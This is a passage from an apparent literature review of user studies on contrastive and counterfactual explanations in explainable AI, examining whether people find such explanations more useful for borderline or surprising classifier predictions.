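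The question was leading, and participants answered it after a detailed introduction to the method. The researchers deliberately showed them no other kind of explanation, because they worried that participants would guess which method was theirs and favour it. Without a comparison, we can't tell from the answers whether people would choose a contrastive explanation over a good one-sided one.

Nearly all participants endorsed the idea of contrast, but they were less enthusiastic about the contrasting images. 100% of the more expert participants and 93% of the less expert agreed that the "support" images helped them understand a correct prediction, compared with 75% and 67% for the "support by contrast" images.

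The survey also included an ambiguous prediction, for which participants saw images supporting each of the two classes. About seven in ten agreed that this explanation helped them understand the prediction, compared with nearly nine in ten for the correct prediction. If people most welcome contrast in close cases, agreement should have been higher for the ambiguous prediction. But the survey used only one example of each kind, so the difference may be due only to the particular images.

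### When the output is not what people expected

If Miller is right that surprise prompts contrastive questions, users who get an unexpected label should want to know why the classifier didn't return the label they expected. Maria Riveiro and Serge Thill tested this in two studies of a text classifier.

The first, *'That's (not) the output I expected!'* (2021), examined two kinds of explanation. "Factual" explanations covered only the class the system had chosen. "Counterfactual" explanations brought in the class the user had expected, which makes them contrastive, with the expected class as the foil. Riveiro and Thill predicted that factual explanations would suit correct outputs, because users expect those, and that counterfactual ones would suit incorrect outputs. They measured participants' understanding of the system and satisfaction with the explanation, among other things. Riveiro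 (2024), in *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies*, reports that the prediction held for factual explanations but not for counterfactual ones.

The unexpected outputs in this study were also wrong, which may have put contrastive explanations at a disadvantage. Suppose the classifier files an article about an election under "sport". An accurate answer to "why sport rather than politics?" might be that the article contains the words "race" and "win". This answers the reader's question, but it may only convince her that the classifier is bad. The result could have been different if the unexpected outputs had been correct.

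For the second study, Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, asked people what they wanted to be told. Participants read scenarios in which a text classifier's output did or did not match expectations. One group chose from a list of explanation types, and 55 other people answered in their own words.

When the output matched expectations, most participants wanted no explanation. Those who did want one mostly wanted to know which features of the text had led to the output. When the output did not match, participants in the multiple-choice group agreed much less. The free-text answers leaned slightly towards what the researchers call a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the system's internal workings produced the output.

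The list of choices may explain part of the difference between the groups. On Riveiro's slides, the choices are factual, counterfactual, hybrid, other information and no explanation. Someone who wanted to know how the classifier worked presumably had to choose "other information". Riveiro and Thill conclude in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* that preferences depend on how a study asks about them, and that this may explain some of the disagreement in the literature. The free-text answers are probably a better guide to what people think of unprompted, but they lean only slightly one way.

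These results support only half of the theory. Surprise seems to make people want an explanation, but it doesn't reliably make them want a contrastive one, even though the scenario supplies an obvious foil.

One possible reply is that a request for the mechanism can be implicitly contrastive. A participant who asks how the classifier arrived at "sport" may well want to know why it didn't choose "politics", and would be satisfied to learn which step led it away from that label. Sorting answers by the type of explanation they mention would miss this. But if every request for an explanation counts as an implicit request for contrast, no survey could ever count against the theory.

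Riveiro's slides also include the suggestion, offered as brainstorming, that people need to learn the basics of how a system works before they can use counterfactuals. If so, participants asked about the mechanism because the classifier was new to them, and a birdwatcher who has used her app for years would ask for contrastive explanations more often than someone who installed it yesterday. That seems plausible, and a study could test it by following the same users over time.

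Jin and colleagues also found in interviews that participants felt less need for an explanation when the AI's prediction agreed with their own, and some would have been satisfied with the prediction alone. Those who wanted more had a practical use for it, such as defending the price of a house to a buyer. When the prediction disagreed with theirs, most wanted to know why, and many asked for a list of the key features. One participant made a contrastive request, asking what made the AI's prediction differ from their own. But disagreement can also remove the demand for an explanation, since some participants who were confident in their own judgement lost trust in the AI and had no interest in its explanation.

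Jönköping University's *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations*, the page for Riveiro's current project, makes a stronger claim. It says that people want an explanation that relates what happened to what they expected, and that earlier studies have demonstrated this for AI systems too. The two text-classifier studies show that expectations affect whether people want an explanation and what kind they want, but not that people want one built around the class they expected. The 2021 study failed to confirm that such an explanation suits them.

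### What a bare "why?" is taken to mean

When a user leaves the foil unstated, an app could fill in the class with the next-highest score. Besch and Gerstenberg's experiment on how listeners infer the foil suggests that this guess may sometimes be wrong.

They gave 200 people fifteen short stories about everyday actions. In one, Sally opens a window, and someone asks why. A quarter of the people chose from three options for what the questioner had meant, such as why Sally opened the window rather than turning on the air conditioning. The others never saw these options. One group judged what would happen next before learning what Sally did, another judged which alternative was closest to what she did, and a third judged what could have happened instead.

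Judgements of what else could have happened accounted for 67% of the variation in which foil people chose. Closeness accounted for 37% and prior expectation for 33%. When the researchers combined all three in one model, closeness added nothing they could clearly detect.

The story about Sally shows how an alternative can come to seem more relevant after the event. In one version, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning works better than the window. Before anyone acts, Frank seems likely to do something. Once Sally has opened the window, the natural question is why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. Similarly, a birdwatcher who expected an app to answer "downy" but gets "crow" may no longer be wondering about downies, and may instead want to know how the app could have missed that the bird was a woodpecker at all.

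The three kinds of judgement overlapped considerably. The alternatives that people thought could have happened were usually also the closest ones, with a correlation of 0.73. If this carried over to classifiers, the runner-up class would often be a reasonable guess at the foil. It is far from certain that it does, because closeness here means how similar two actions seem to a reader, not how close two scores are. The participants were also interpreting a question that someone else had supposedly asked, so the study measures what listeners think a questioner means, which may differ from what real questioners mean.

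Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same stories to four language models, which matters because a chatbot asked only "why?" also has to choose a foil. Llama-3.1-70B picked the most popular human answer in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2 did so in 10. Two smaller models did so in 6 and 5. Even in the better models, the choice of foil was not consistently related to their judgements about what could have happened. The researchers recommend that people state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question. Newer models may well guess the foil better, but they don't have to guess if the user types "why hairy rather than downy?"

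### More than one example at the edge

Software testers work with boundaries like a classifier's. A program that checks email addresses, for instance, accepts an address with one dot in the middle of the name and rejects the same address with two dots in a row. Testers look for such pairs of similar inputs with different outputs because programs often fail there. In *Understanding on the Edge*, Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026) had the language model GPT-4.1 write a short explanation for each of twenty pairs. Twenty-seven software professionals rated the explanations, and six of them gave interviews.

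The average usefulness rating was 3.7 out of 5. In the interviews, participants said that a good explanation should make clear what lies on each side of the boundary, and they wanted more pairs from nearby. One asked for more examples of values and how they change the output. The researchers therefore recommended showing at least one more pair on either side of the original one.

The invented woodpecker classifier shows why this might help. It labels a borderline bird with a body size of 0.55 "hairy" if its bill is 0.50 and "downy" if its bill is 0.47. From this pair, a user could conclude that a hairy woodpecker's bill must measure nearly half the scale. But the classifier labels a bird with a body size of 0.9 "hairy" if its bill is 0.35 and "downy" if its bill is 0.33. The second pair shows that the bill limit depends on body size, which a user could not learn from any single counterfactual.

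A tester's job is to find out where a program changes its behaviour, while most users of a classifier only want to know about the case in front of them. These participants had also just spent about an hour on boundary pairs, so it is not surprising that they thought to ask for more. More examples can also confuse people. In Jin and colleagues' study, some participants struggled with a card of similar birds that had different labels, and one complained that it offered "too many choices". Software engineers are used to reading such pairs, but other users may prefer one clear difference to an accurate picture of the boundary.

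### Close for the user or close for the model

Most of this evidence concerns cases that people find close or surprising. Jin and colleagues chose birds that people find hard to tell apart, and the program in their study was a mock-up with no real scores. Riveiro and Thill varied what the user expected. The ambiguous prediction in the AIDE survey involved a kind of case that even people find hard to label. The software pairs did lie on a real boundary in the program, but the researchers had selected them and presented them as boundary cases. A user of an ordinary app doesn't know that a case is borderline for the model unless the app shows it.

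Some people do want to be told when a program is unsure. One participant in Jin and colleagues' study expected it to offer choices in that case, such as a 99% chance of an indigo bunting and an 89% chance of a finch. If these are competing labels, the figures can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100%, and the researchers found that some participants had trouble understanding uncertainty in general. But it is clear enough that this participant wanted to know the call was close, and a list of alternatives can show that without explaining why the program chose one of them.

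Another participant, discussing house prices, wanted to know why their own estimate was wrong if the AI was highly certain of a different one. This is one remark about predicting a number rather than a class, but it fits the suspicion that people are most surprised when the margin is wide.

Asking for an explanation in an interview also takes no effort, but reading one in everyday use takes time. One participant who agreed with the AI's prediction said that he or she would "not even waste my time" on that. What people say they want is a useful guide to what an app should make available, but a poor guide to how often they would open the explanation and an even poorer one to whether it would help them.

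A birdwatcher who can't decide between the two woodpeckers before the app answers has no firm expectation for the label to match or violate. She falls between the two conditions that Riveiro and Thill compared, so their results don't show whether she would want no explanation, a mechanism or a contrast. Yet it seems most natural to ask "why this one rather than that one?" in a case like hers.

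## Rating studies: when people call a contrastive explanation useful

In a rating study, people read an explanation and then rate how useful, clear or convincing they find it. This tests approval more directly than an interview does, because participants judge an actual explanation instead of an imagined one. But two explanations rarely differ only in whether they are contrastive. One may also be longer, better worded, or closer to what the reader already believed, and any of these could raise its rating.

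An early study of faces has this problem. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, explained a neural network that sorted photographs of celebrities by age, sex and whether they were smiling. Their method searches for a "pertinent negative", something absent from the image that would change the label if added. For a handwritten 3, it might be the stroke that would turn it into a 5. For one photograph that the network labelled a young smiling man, it was makeup, bangs and a second hair colour, which changed the label to an old smiling woman. The method also finds a "pertinent positive", a small part of the image that alone is enough to produce the original label.

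In a survey of 200 people, Luss and colleagues compared both kinds of explanation with two common ways of highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a label. Participants preferred the pertinent negatives. But they may have preferred them because a pertinent negative is a list of named attributes, such as "makeup", while the other three explanations highlight patches of the photograph and leave viewers to work out what matters about them. The additions to the young man's face also changed his age and sex together, so someone who wanted to know why the network called him young rather than old couldn't tell which additions were relevant. A high rating doesn't show whether participants noticed this.

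### Explaining a broken expectation

*Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem of comparing words with pictures by comparing two written explanations. A decision tree is a classifier made of questions, in which each answer leads to another question or to a class. One tree sorted applications to a childcare centre into "priority acceptance", "waiting list" and "rejection", starting with the child's health and current childcare. Another predicted whether a telecom company's customers would stay or leave.

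The basic explanation in this study is one-sided and only lists the answers along the path. The contrastive version, which Maruf and colleagues call conflict-based, starts with what a reasonable person might have expected. For example, one child is in average health, already has good childcare, and has parents with demanding jobs. In the data, 54% of children with good childcare went on the waiting list and only 11% got priority, so one might expect the waiting list, but the tree predicts priority. The explanation gives the two percentages and then the reason they mislead here: among children in average health whose parents have demanding jobs, those with good childcare are almost certain to get priority.

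The program finds such expectations by counting how often each class occurs among the training cases with a given feature value. If a value suggests a class other than the predicted one, the program can build an explanation around it. If several values do, it picks the one that does so most strongly. It has no information about what a particular user expected.

Of the 83 people in the experiment, 41 imagined running the childcare centre and 42 imagined working in sales for the telecom company. For each case, they saw its features and how often each class occurred with each feature value. They guessed the outcome, and then saw the tree's prediction with both explanations side by side. The researchers used only cases that had a conflict to explain, and chose those with the strongest conflicts.

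Each participant judged five or six cases. For nursery places, participants preferred the conflict-based explanation in 112 judgements and the basic one in 45. For telecom customers, the figures were 117 and 78. Participants also rated how well each explanation helped them understand the AI's reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 5. For nursery places, the conflict-based explanations scored 3.61 and the basic ones 3.02. For telecom customers, the scores were 3.49 and 3.33, but this difference was not statistically significant.

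The results differ depending on whether the participant had expected the prediction. The "not expected" category includes participants who said they couldn't decide, so for them these cases were truly borderline.

| | Preferred conflict-based | Preferred basic | Both or neither | Rated understanding: conflict-based | Rated understanding: basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery, expected | 74 | 35 | 29 | 3.61 | 3.20 |
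| Nursery, not expected | 38 | 10 | 19 | 3.61 | 2.66 |
| Telecom, expected | 78 | 72 | 42 | 3.45 | 3.35 |
| Telecom, not expected | 39 | 6 | 15 | 3.62 | 3.25 |

For predictions about telecom customers, participants were almost evenly split when they had expected the prediction, but favoured contrast by more than six to one when they hadn't. This is good evidence that people like contrast more when they expected another outcome or couldn't choose between the two. For predictions about nursery places, the shift was in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance. Participants there preferred the conflict-based explanation by about two to one even when they had guessed correctly, so surprise can't be the only reason for its appeal.

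In the nursery cases, the conflict-based explanation scored 3.61 for understanding whether or not participants had expected the prediction. The basic explanation scored lower when they hadn't. A list of reasons for "priority" seems adequate for someone who expected priority, but it leaves others wondering why the prediction wasn't the waiting list. Contrastive explanations did worse in Riveiro and Thill's 2021 study, where the unexpected outputs were also wrong, but in the nursery cases the conflict-based explanation gave participants a reason to accept the prediction.

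The expectation that the program treated as plausible was often not the one the participant held. Although the researchers had picked the strongest conflicts, participants correctly guessed the tree's prediction in about two-thirds of the nursery judgements and three-quarters of the telecom ones. This may be why nursery participants who had guessed correctly found more irrelevant, misleading or contradictory material in the conflict-based explanations than in the basic ones. Those who had not guessed correctly found no more in one type of explanation than in the other.

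Participants who felt they understood the AI's reasoning were also more willing to act on its prediction, with a correlation of 0.62 for nursery places and 0.64 for telecom customers. The feeling of understanding may make people more willing to act, or people who like an explanation may rate it highly on every question. If the feeling does make them more willing, a higher rating is not necessarily good, because an explanation that made people readier to act on every prediction would also make them readier to act on the wrong ones. The telecom tree was wrong about one in five of the cases set aside to test it, and participants knew only its overall accuracy.

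### Surprise without a close call

In the childcare example, the prediction could be surprising even though the case was not borderline. The tree gave priority a probability near 100%, far above "waiting list", but anyone who knew how rarely children with good childcare get priority could reasonably ask why this child wasn't on the waiting list. The other nursery explanations that Maruf and colleagues print also have predictions with probabilities near 100%. If these are typical, participants' preference for contrast came largely from cases that were not borderline.

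However, a small change can sometimes alter the prediction even when the margin is wide. In the childcare case, the tree was almost certain, but it would have put the child on the waiting list if the parents' employment had been one step less demanding. The counterfactual explanation could therefore have been very short. With the woodpecker formula, a wider margin always meant a greater distance to the boundary, but a decision tree gives the same score to every case that ends up at the same point, however close that case is to a dividing line.

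Surprise and brevity are two of the main reasons for expecting contrast to suit borderline cases, and both are present in this case even though the margin is wide. But Maruf and colleagues didn't compare certain predictions with uncertain ones, so a small margin might still have made contrast more appealing.

### More words or more contrast

The conflict-based explanations averaged 60 words and the basic ones 29. Each conflict-based explanation contained everything in the basic one and added the expectation, so participants may have preferred it because it told them more. Maruf and colleagues cite earlier research in which people generally preferred longer explanations.

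They reply that length can't be the only factor, because some of the longer explanations were no more popular than the short ones. One type, used when the predicted class was the expected one, described a feature that seemed likely to matter but had no effect. It added many words but no alternative class. Participants preferred it to the basic version by only 8 to 6 for nursery places, and they preferred the basic version by 20 to 14 for telecom customers. When the longer explanation named another class that the data had made plausible, and the feature behind that expectation did affect the prediction, participants preferred it by 33 to 13 and 23 to 6. This is probably the experiment's best evidence that contrast between classes matters in addition to length, although the two types of explanation were used for different cases.

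The confound is reversed in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026), where the contrastive explanations were shorter. The study concerns software agents (programs that choose actions to reach a goal) rather than classifiers. Its method answers a contrastive question by removing from the full explanation of an action whatever doesn't help explain why the agent chose it over the foil. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation of why it fetched the card has six parts, while the explanation of why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's has two: its own card was available, and it preferred to use that one.

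Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. Some read full explanations, some read contrastive ones and some read none, and at the end everyone compared the two versions. Participants preferred the contrastive version in two situations and the full version in two others, and had no clear preference in the last two. The group that read full explanations and the group that read contrastive ones rated their quality about the same.

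Contrastive explanations did better than full ones on trust. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 among people who read contrastive explanations and 3.0 among those who read full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. But people who read no explanation gave medians of 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, and neither kind of explanation differed significantly from having none. The contrastive explanations may have looked good mainly because the full ones put people off.

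In one of the situations where people preferred the full version, the robot turned a pancake with a spatula, and the foil was tossing it. The contrastive explanation left out the fact that the pancake was ready to turn, because that was an equally good reason to toss it. Winikoff suggests that participants may not have considered tossing a likely option. If they wanted to know why the robot turned the pancake at that moment, the explanation left out the reason they were looking for.

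People also preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones in a larger study, *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025). Each of the 698 participants read one of six stories about an AI decision that affected them, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and then ranked six styles of explanation. The "complete" style listed all the factors behind the decision. A counterfactual style described what would have changed it. Two contrastive styles compared the person with someone who had received the opposite outcome, or with the person's own past. The last two styles pointed to other people with the same outcome.

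The complete style ranked highest overall on sufficiency, understandability, usefulness, trust and general preference. The counterfactual style ranked second to last on sufficiency and understandability. Participants found it harder to pick out what was important in the complete explanations, but said these helped them most in understanding the decision. The contrastive and counterfactual styles gave only the few facts that separated one outcome from another. Many participants praised this brevity in their comments, and it is supposed to be an advantage of contrast, but it seems to have hurt these styles in the rankings more than it helped.

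The complete style wasn't rated higher in every scenario. When a driving app predicted a late arrival, the explanation that compared a snowy journey with the driver's usual one was rated about as highly. So was the explanation that compared a patient at high risk of a heart condition with a healthier person. A contrast can apparently make up for its brevity when it uses a comparison that people would naturally make themselves.

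### Wanting a different outcome

Participants preferred contrastive explanations only in the story about a refused loan. They favoured the counterfactual, which described the job and income that would have secured the loan, and the comparison with a successful applicant. The applicant in Ahn and Alikhani's story has always been careful with money, so the refusal surprises her. She also wants a loan and could use the explanation to improve her next application. No participants read about an approved loan, so the rankings don't show how much of the preference came from surprise and how much from wanting a different result.

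In their second experiment, Maruf and colleagues asked 89 people to imagine being three patients in turn. Participants saw a decision tree's prediction of each patient's risk of heart disease, along with a basic explanation. The goal was to understand the AI's reasoning for one patient, to change the prediction for another and to keep it for the third. Participants then chose at least three of six follow-up questions and rated the answers.

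Two of the questions concerned the other class. For example, the tree placed a 57-year-old man at high risk. Participants who asked why the man wasn't at low risk got a contrastive explanation, which was that about 60% of men in his age group with his level of HDL, the "good" cholesterol, were at low risk, but his high total cholesterol put him at high risk. Participants who asked how the man could get a low-risk prediction got a set of counterfactuals, which were to lower his total cholesterol or improve his HDL.

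Participants chose the "how" question 63 times when the goal was to understand the AI, 79 times when it was to change the prediction and 60 times when it was to keep it. They chose "why not?" 48, 31 and 30 times for the same goals. Almost everyone stopped at three questions, so if the 89 participants had picked at random, each question would have been chosen about 45 times per goal. Participants were interested in the other class, but mostly in how to reach it. Even when the goal was to understand the AI, they chose "why not?" only slightly more often than they would have at random.

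The ratings follow the same pattern. When the goal was to change the prediction, participants rated the "how" answer 6.27 out of 7 for usefulness and the basic explanation 5.12. When the goal was to understand the AI, they rated "how" 6.05, the basic explanation 5.90 and "why not?" 5.81, with no significant differences. Participants had already read the basic explanation, which left the later answers less to explain, and scores this close to the maximum leave little room for improvement. Each goal was also paired with only one patient, so some of the difference between goals may come from the patients. Because only 13% of the predictions were unexpected, the researchers couldn't check whether surprise mattered here as it had in the first experiment.

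*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025), a study of automated rooms, had similar results. Its 17 participants saw six puzzling scenes, such as a loudspeaker that was on when they might have expected it to be off. The causal explanation gave the conditions that had turned the loudspeaker on, while the counterfactual said that it would have been off if a meeting had been under way. Participants had no clear overall preference. They tended to prefer counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation and the explanation suggested something they could do, and causal explanations when they were short of time.

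Participants also rated the language of the causal explanations higher than that of the counterfactuals (4.24 versus 2.94 out of 5), but they rated the content almost equally (3.53 versus 3.65). Some of the low ratings for counterfactuals in other studies may therefore be due to awkward "would have been" sentences. This evidence is weak because the study had only 17 participants and used fixed rules instead of a classifier.

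Many counterfactuals suggest no sensible action. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, tested explanations of a neural network that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five patients, 39 nurses and physicians saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a rule stating conditions sufficient for the prediction. One counterfactual lowered the patient's heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen supply and raised the blood pressure. Clinicians already know that a patient with healthier readings would be at lower risk. Following the counterfactual as advice could be dangerous, because turning down the oxygen does not help a patient who needs it.

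Participants rated the attributions 0.74 for improving their understanding of the model, the counterfactuals 0.55 and the rules 0.52, on a scale from −2 to +2. For trust in the predictions, the ratings were 0.54, 0.37 and 0.30, in the same order. The advantage of attributions was small but statistically significant on both measures. When participants rated each type in general at the end, attributions again scored highest on both, but the differences were not significant.

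The design was unlikely to reveal the strengths of contrastive explanations. All five patients were at high risk, and a clinician had checked that they looked high-risk, so the predictions probably surprised few participants. The attributions also covered five to seven features, compared with three to five for the counterfactuals, and included every feature in the other two explanations.

However, 30 of the 39 clinicians preferred attributions that showed only the few most important features to ones that showed them all. This may differ from what Ahn and Alikhani's participants preferred simply because the hospital model used 55 features measured at many points in time, while a complete explanation of a loan decision fits in a short paragraph. Eighteen clinicians wanted several types of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals. People who rate counterfactuals below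 attributions may therefore still welcome them as an addition.

### Agreement with what people already believe

Some of the clearest support for contrastive explanations comes from expert birdwatchers. In *User-Centric Enhancements to Explainable AI Algorithms for Image Classification*, Soltani, Kaufman and Pazzani asked 19 of them to judge heatmaps, which colour the parts of a photograph that mattered to a classifier. The 24 photographs showed ten species in five easily confused pairs, such as two ducks, the common goldeneye and Barrow's goldeneye. Each photograph appeared once with a standard heatmap for the correct species and once with a contrastive one. The researchers made the contrastive heatmap by subtracting the similar species' heatmap from the standard one, point by point, so that areas supporting both species faded. They also chose which similar species to use as the foil.

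Both explanations were heatmaps, so neither length nor wording could explain a difference in ratings. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the highlighting emphasised the areas they thought important for identification, and that they would recommend it to help identify the bird. Median agreement rose from 4.5 with the standard heatmaps to 5.0 with the contrastive ones for the first statement, and from 4.0 to 5.0 for the second. Participants correctly identified 86.0% of the birds with the contrastive heatmaps and 84.9% with the standard ones, not a significant difference.

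These species look similar to people, but the photographs were probably not borderline cases for the classifier. Soltani and colleagues report that most neural networks have an error rate below 2% on this collection. The study therefore supports contrasting similar classes, but it is not evidence for contrastive explanations when the classifier's margin is small.

Averaging heatmaps, which involves no foil, also raised the ratings. In a separate study with 26 other experts, Soltani and colleagues averaged the heatmaps from 11 networks that had learned the same task. Each network tended to pick up some of the useful marks and miss others, so the averaged heatmap showed more of them, and irrelevant areas became fainter. The median ratings rose from 4.0 to 5.5 and from 3.0 to 5.0. These gains are larger than those from contrast, but the comparison is rough because the two groups of experts also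 rated the standard heatmaps differently.

Both changes may have worked by making the heatmaps look more like a page from a field guide. The birdwatchers rated statements about whether the highlighting matched their own view of the bird, not whether it helped anyone understand the classifier. If an app had learned to recognise hairy woodpeckers by the type of feeder they visit, an accurate heatmap would highlight the feeder, and experts would rightly decline to recommend it for identifying birds. A heatmap that highlighted the bill would misrepresent how the app recognises the bird, but would probably get a higher rating.

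Prior beliefs also influenced Ahn and Alikhani's participants. In their comments, 135 of the 698 justified their rankings by naming features that they thought should or shouldn't matter, such as income for a loan. They did so more often for loans and films than for medical decisions, about which most people have fewer opinions. This makes short contrastive explanations risky. One that cites only income will please people who believe that income decides loans and disappoint those who don't, whereas a complete list includes features that each group considers relevant.

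Thirteen participants disliked any comparison, and others disliked being compared with other people. One commented that everyone's circumstances are different. This should matter less for a birdwatching app, because it compares birds rather than people.

### The effect of novelty

People may also rate an explanation highly because they haven't seen one like it before. Brown and colleagues' study offers a limited check, because participants rated the same three types of explanation for five patients in a row. Their trust ratings did not change significantly from the first patient to the later ones. But participants were also asked to rank the features that best showed each patient's risk, and to revise the ranking after each explanation if it had changed their minds. They made fewer revisions for the later patients than for the first.

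The whole survey took 48 minutes on average, and the other studies were also short. A birdwatcher who uses an app every weekend might read dozens of times a year that the bill is too long for a downy woodpecker. She could come to rely on that sentence or stop reading it, and ratings from a single session don't show which is more likely.

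## Experiments that vary how close the case or the comparison is to the boundary

Most rating studies compare kinds of explanation without controlling how close the cases or comparisons are to the class boundary. Researchers who have studied closeness more directly have asked whether an explanation helps more when the case itself is borderline for the model, and whether the example used for comparison should be near the boundary. These questions are easy to confuse, but they can have different answers because the case and the comparison can vary independently. For example, a birdwatcher could see a photograph of an unmistakable hairy woodpecker next to a downy woodpecker with an unusually long bill, or a borderline photograph next to a typical downy.

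### When the case itself is borderline

Many classifiers report a confidence score with each label, which tells users roughly how close the case is to the boundary. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, tried to explain that score. They defined confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes. When there are only two classes, and one of them has probability P, the formula is:

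confidence = |2P − 1|

This score is lowest at the boundary, as Le, Miller and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, an earlier account of the same experiments. The borderline woodpecker, with a 55% probability of being a hairy, would get a confidence of 10%, while the clear one, at 99%, would get 98%.

The explanations described changes to the input that would alter the classifier's confidence but not the predicted class, so they are not counterfactuals in the usual sense. In one example, a classifier predicts with 57.8% confidence that a 63-year-old service worker earns less than $50,000. If the same person were a manager, the prediction would be the same but the confidence would fall to 30.1%. The foil is a different level of confidence, so the explanation addresses why the confidence is at its current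 level.

Le and colleagues ran one experiment on income and another on whether employees would leave their company, with 90 participants in each. A third of the participants saw altered examples in a table, and another third saw a graph of how the classifier's confidence varied with one feature. The control group saw only people's details and the predicted class. In each of ten questions, participants saw three people with the same predicted class and had to choose the one about whom the classifier would be most confident, or say that they didn't have enough information. They earned one point for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one.

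Both groups with explanations did better than the control group in both experiments. Effects are given on a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect. In the income experiment, the effects on this measure of understanding were 0.41 for the table and 0.62 for the graph. In the employee experiment, they were 0.85 for the table and 0.87 for the graph. Participants with explanations also trusted the model more, with effects between 0.21 and 0.51.

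These effects are large, but the control group never saw a confidence figure, so its members had to guess what raised the classifier's confidence, while the other participants could read this from their explanations. In the question that Le and colleagues print, the three people differ only in occupation, and explanations like those they show list the classifier's confidence for the same three occupations. The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score, so the occupations rank in the same order for everyone with the same predicted class. A participant could therefore answer correctly by copying the order from the explanation. A control group that saw confidence figures for a few unrelated people would have shown how much the altered examples contributed.

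The reasons participants gave suggest that many did copy. For categorical features, such as occupation, about 90% or more of the correct answers relied on a matching example and mentioned no general pattern. For numerical features, nearly all the correct answers cited a trend, so these participants had learned something they could apply to new values. Other participants relied on the nearest example even for numerical features. One had seen a table in which a daily pay rate of 400 went with the highest confidence that an employee would leave. Lower pay actually raised that confidence, but when asked to choose between rates of 200, 201 and 247, the participant chose 247 because it was closest to 400.

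Le and colleagues report their results by experiment and by format, but not by how confident the classifier was. Such a breakdown would have been awkward, because each question showed three people side by side, and the classifier's confidence differed between them. The experiments are good evidence that people can learn what moves a case towards the boundary or away from it, but they don't show whether people gain more from an explanation when a case is already close.

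The trust questionnaire has a similar limit, because participants filled it in once, at the end, about the model as a whole. Someone who understood the scores should trust a prediction made with 98% confidence more than one made with 10%, but an overall rise in trust doesn't show whether participants made that distinction.

### Information or exposed doubt

Explaining a borderline decision can also worsen users' impressions of a system. In 2011, Brian Lim and Anind Dey published a large controlled experiment on two context-aware applications, one that responded to the user's location and one that responded to sounds. Explanations improved users' impressions of an application when it was highly certain, and harmed them when it behaved appropriately but showed low certainty.

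These lower ratings don't necessarily count against explaining borderline cases, where users are supposed to need explanations most, because a user can think less of an app and still be better off. Suppose the app correctly labels a bird "hairy" and then shows that it gave the label a probability of only 55%. If that figure is accurate, about 45 in every 100 such labels are wrong. A birdwatcher who becomes more careful with them has learned something true, even though this particular label was right. She has been misled only if she also becomes wary of labels the app gives with 99% probability. Either reaction could lower her rating of the app.

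The result is compatible with the higher trust that Le and colleagues found. Their participants judged strangers' incomes and careers and had no stake in whether the predictions were right. They also judged the model only once overall, though it was confident about some people and unsure about others. Lim and Dey distinguished between high and low certainty, and between appropriate and inappropriate behaviour. An explanation could raise trust on average but lower it for uncertain cases, which is roughly what a designer should want.

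A close call is worth explaining if the user learns why the classifier is uncertain as well as how uncertain it is. If the woodpecker's 55% is low only because hairy woodpeckers were rare in the training photographs, and they are common at her feeder, the birdwatcher has reason to accept the label. If the photograph is blurred, she should take another. The percentage alone doesn't help her choose between these responses.

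An experiment could measure the difference by showing one group only the confidence figure and another group the figure with a contrastive explanation. Both groups would see borderline and clear cases and say how far they would rely on each label. Le and colleagues compared explanations with a condition that had no confidence figure, so they couldn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the figure.

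### Near misses and far misses

The idea that a comparison example should lie close to the boundary predates explainable AI. In 1970 Patrick Winston showed that a program learns the concept of an arch more quickly from near misses, structures that fail to be arches in only a few respects. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, proposed that near misses should also help people understand what a machine has learned.

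Their method starts from a logical rule, such as "X is Y's grandfather if X is male and a parent of one of Y's parents." It replaces part of the rule with its opposite and looks for real cases that fit the altered rule. To explain why Ian is Kate's grandfather, it can replace "male" with "female" and find Kate's grandmother, Jodie. It can also change both "parent" relations to "child" and find Ian's grandson, Mat. The chain from Ian to Kate runs through her father, Tom. Putting Jodie in Ian's place changes one person in that chain, while the grandson example changes two, so the method counts the grandmother as the nearer miss.

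Rabold and colleagues asked 73 people which explanations were more helpful. In the family task, participants imagined explaining "grandfather" to a friend whose culture defines family relations differently. In the other task, they imagined using toy blocks to teach a five-year-old what an arch is. An arch had two upright blocks that didn't touch, with a triangular block on top. In the near miss the uprights touched, and in the far miss the top block was also rectangular.

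Participants first compared the four kinds of explanation two at a time. Each kind appeared in half of the comparisons, so it could receive at most 50% of the choices. Participants later rated each kind from 1 to 5 for particular purposes.

| | Share of choices: family | Share of choices: arches | Helps with the general concept: family / arches | Helps with what the concept excludes: family / arches |
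|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 43% | 30% | 4.97 / 4.45 | 2.95 / 3.25 |
| Positive example | 37% | 45% | 4.52 / 4.70 | 2.62 / 2.73 |
| Near miss | 17% | 18% | 2.93 / 2.70 | 4.30 / 3.95 |
| Far miss | 3% | 8% | 2.19 / 2.36 | 3.67 / 3.82 |

Near misses did better than far misses, but both did clearly worse than a rule or a positive example. Near misses came first only for showing what a concept excludes. This exception matters for contrastive explanation, because "why not downy?" is a question about what excludes a bird from a class. Even then, their advantage over far misses was only 0.13 points for arches, compared with 0.63 for the family relation.

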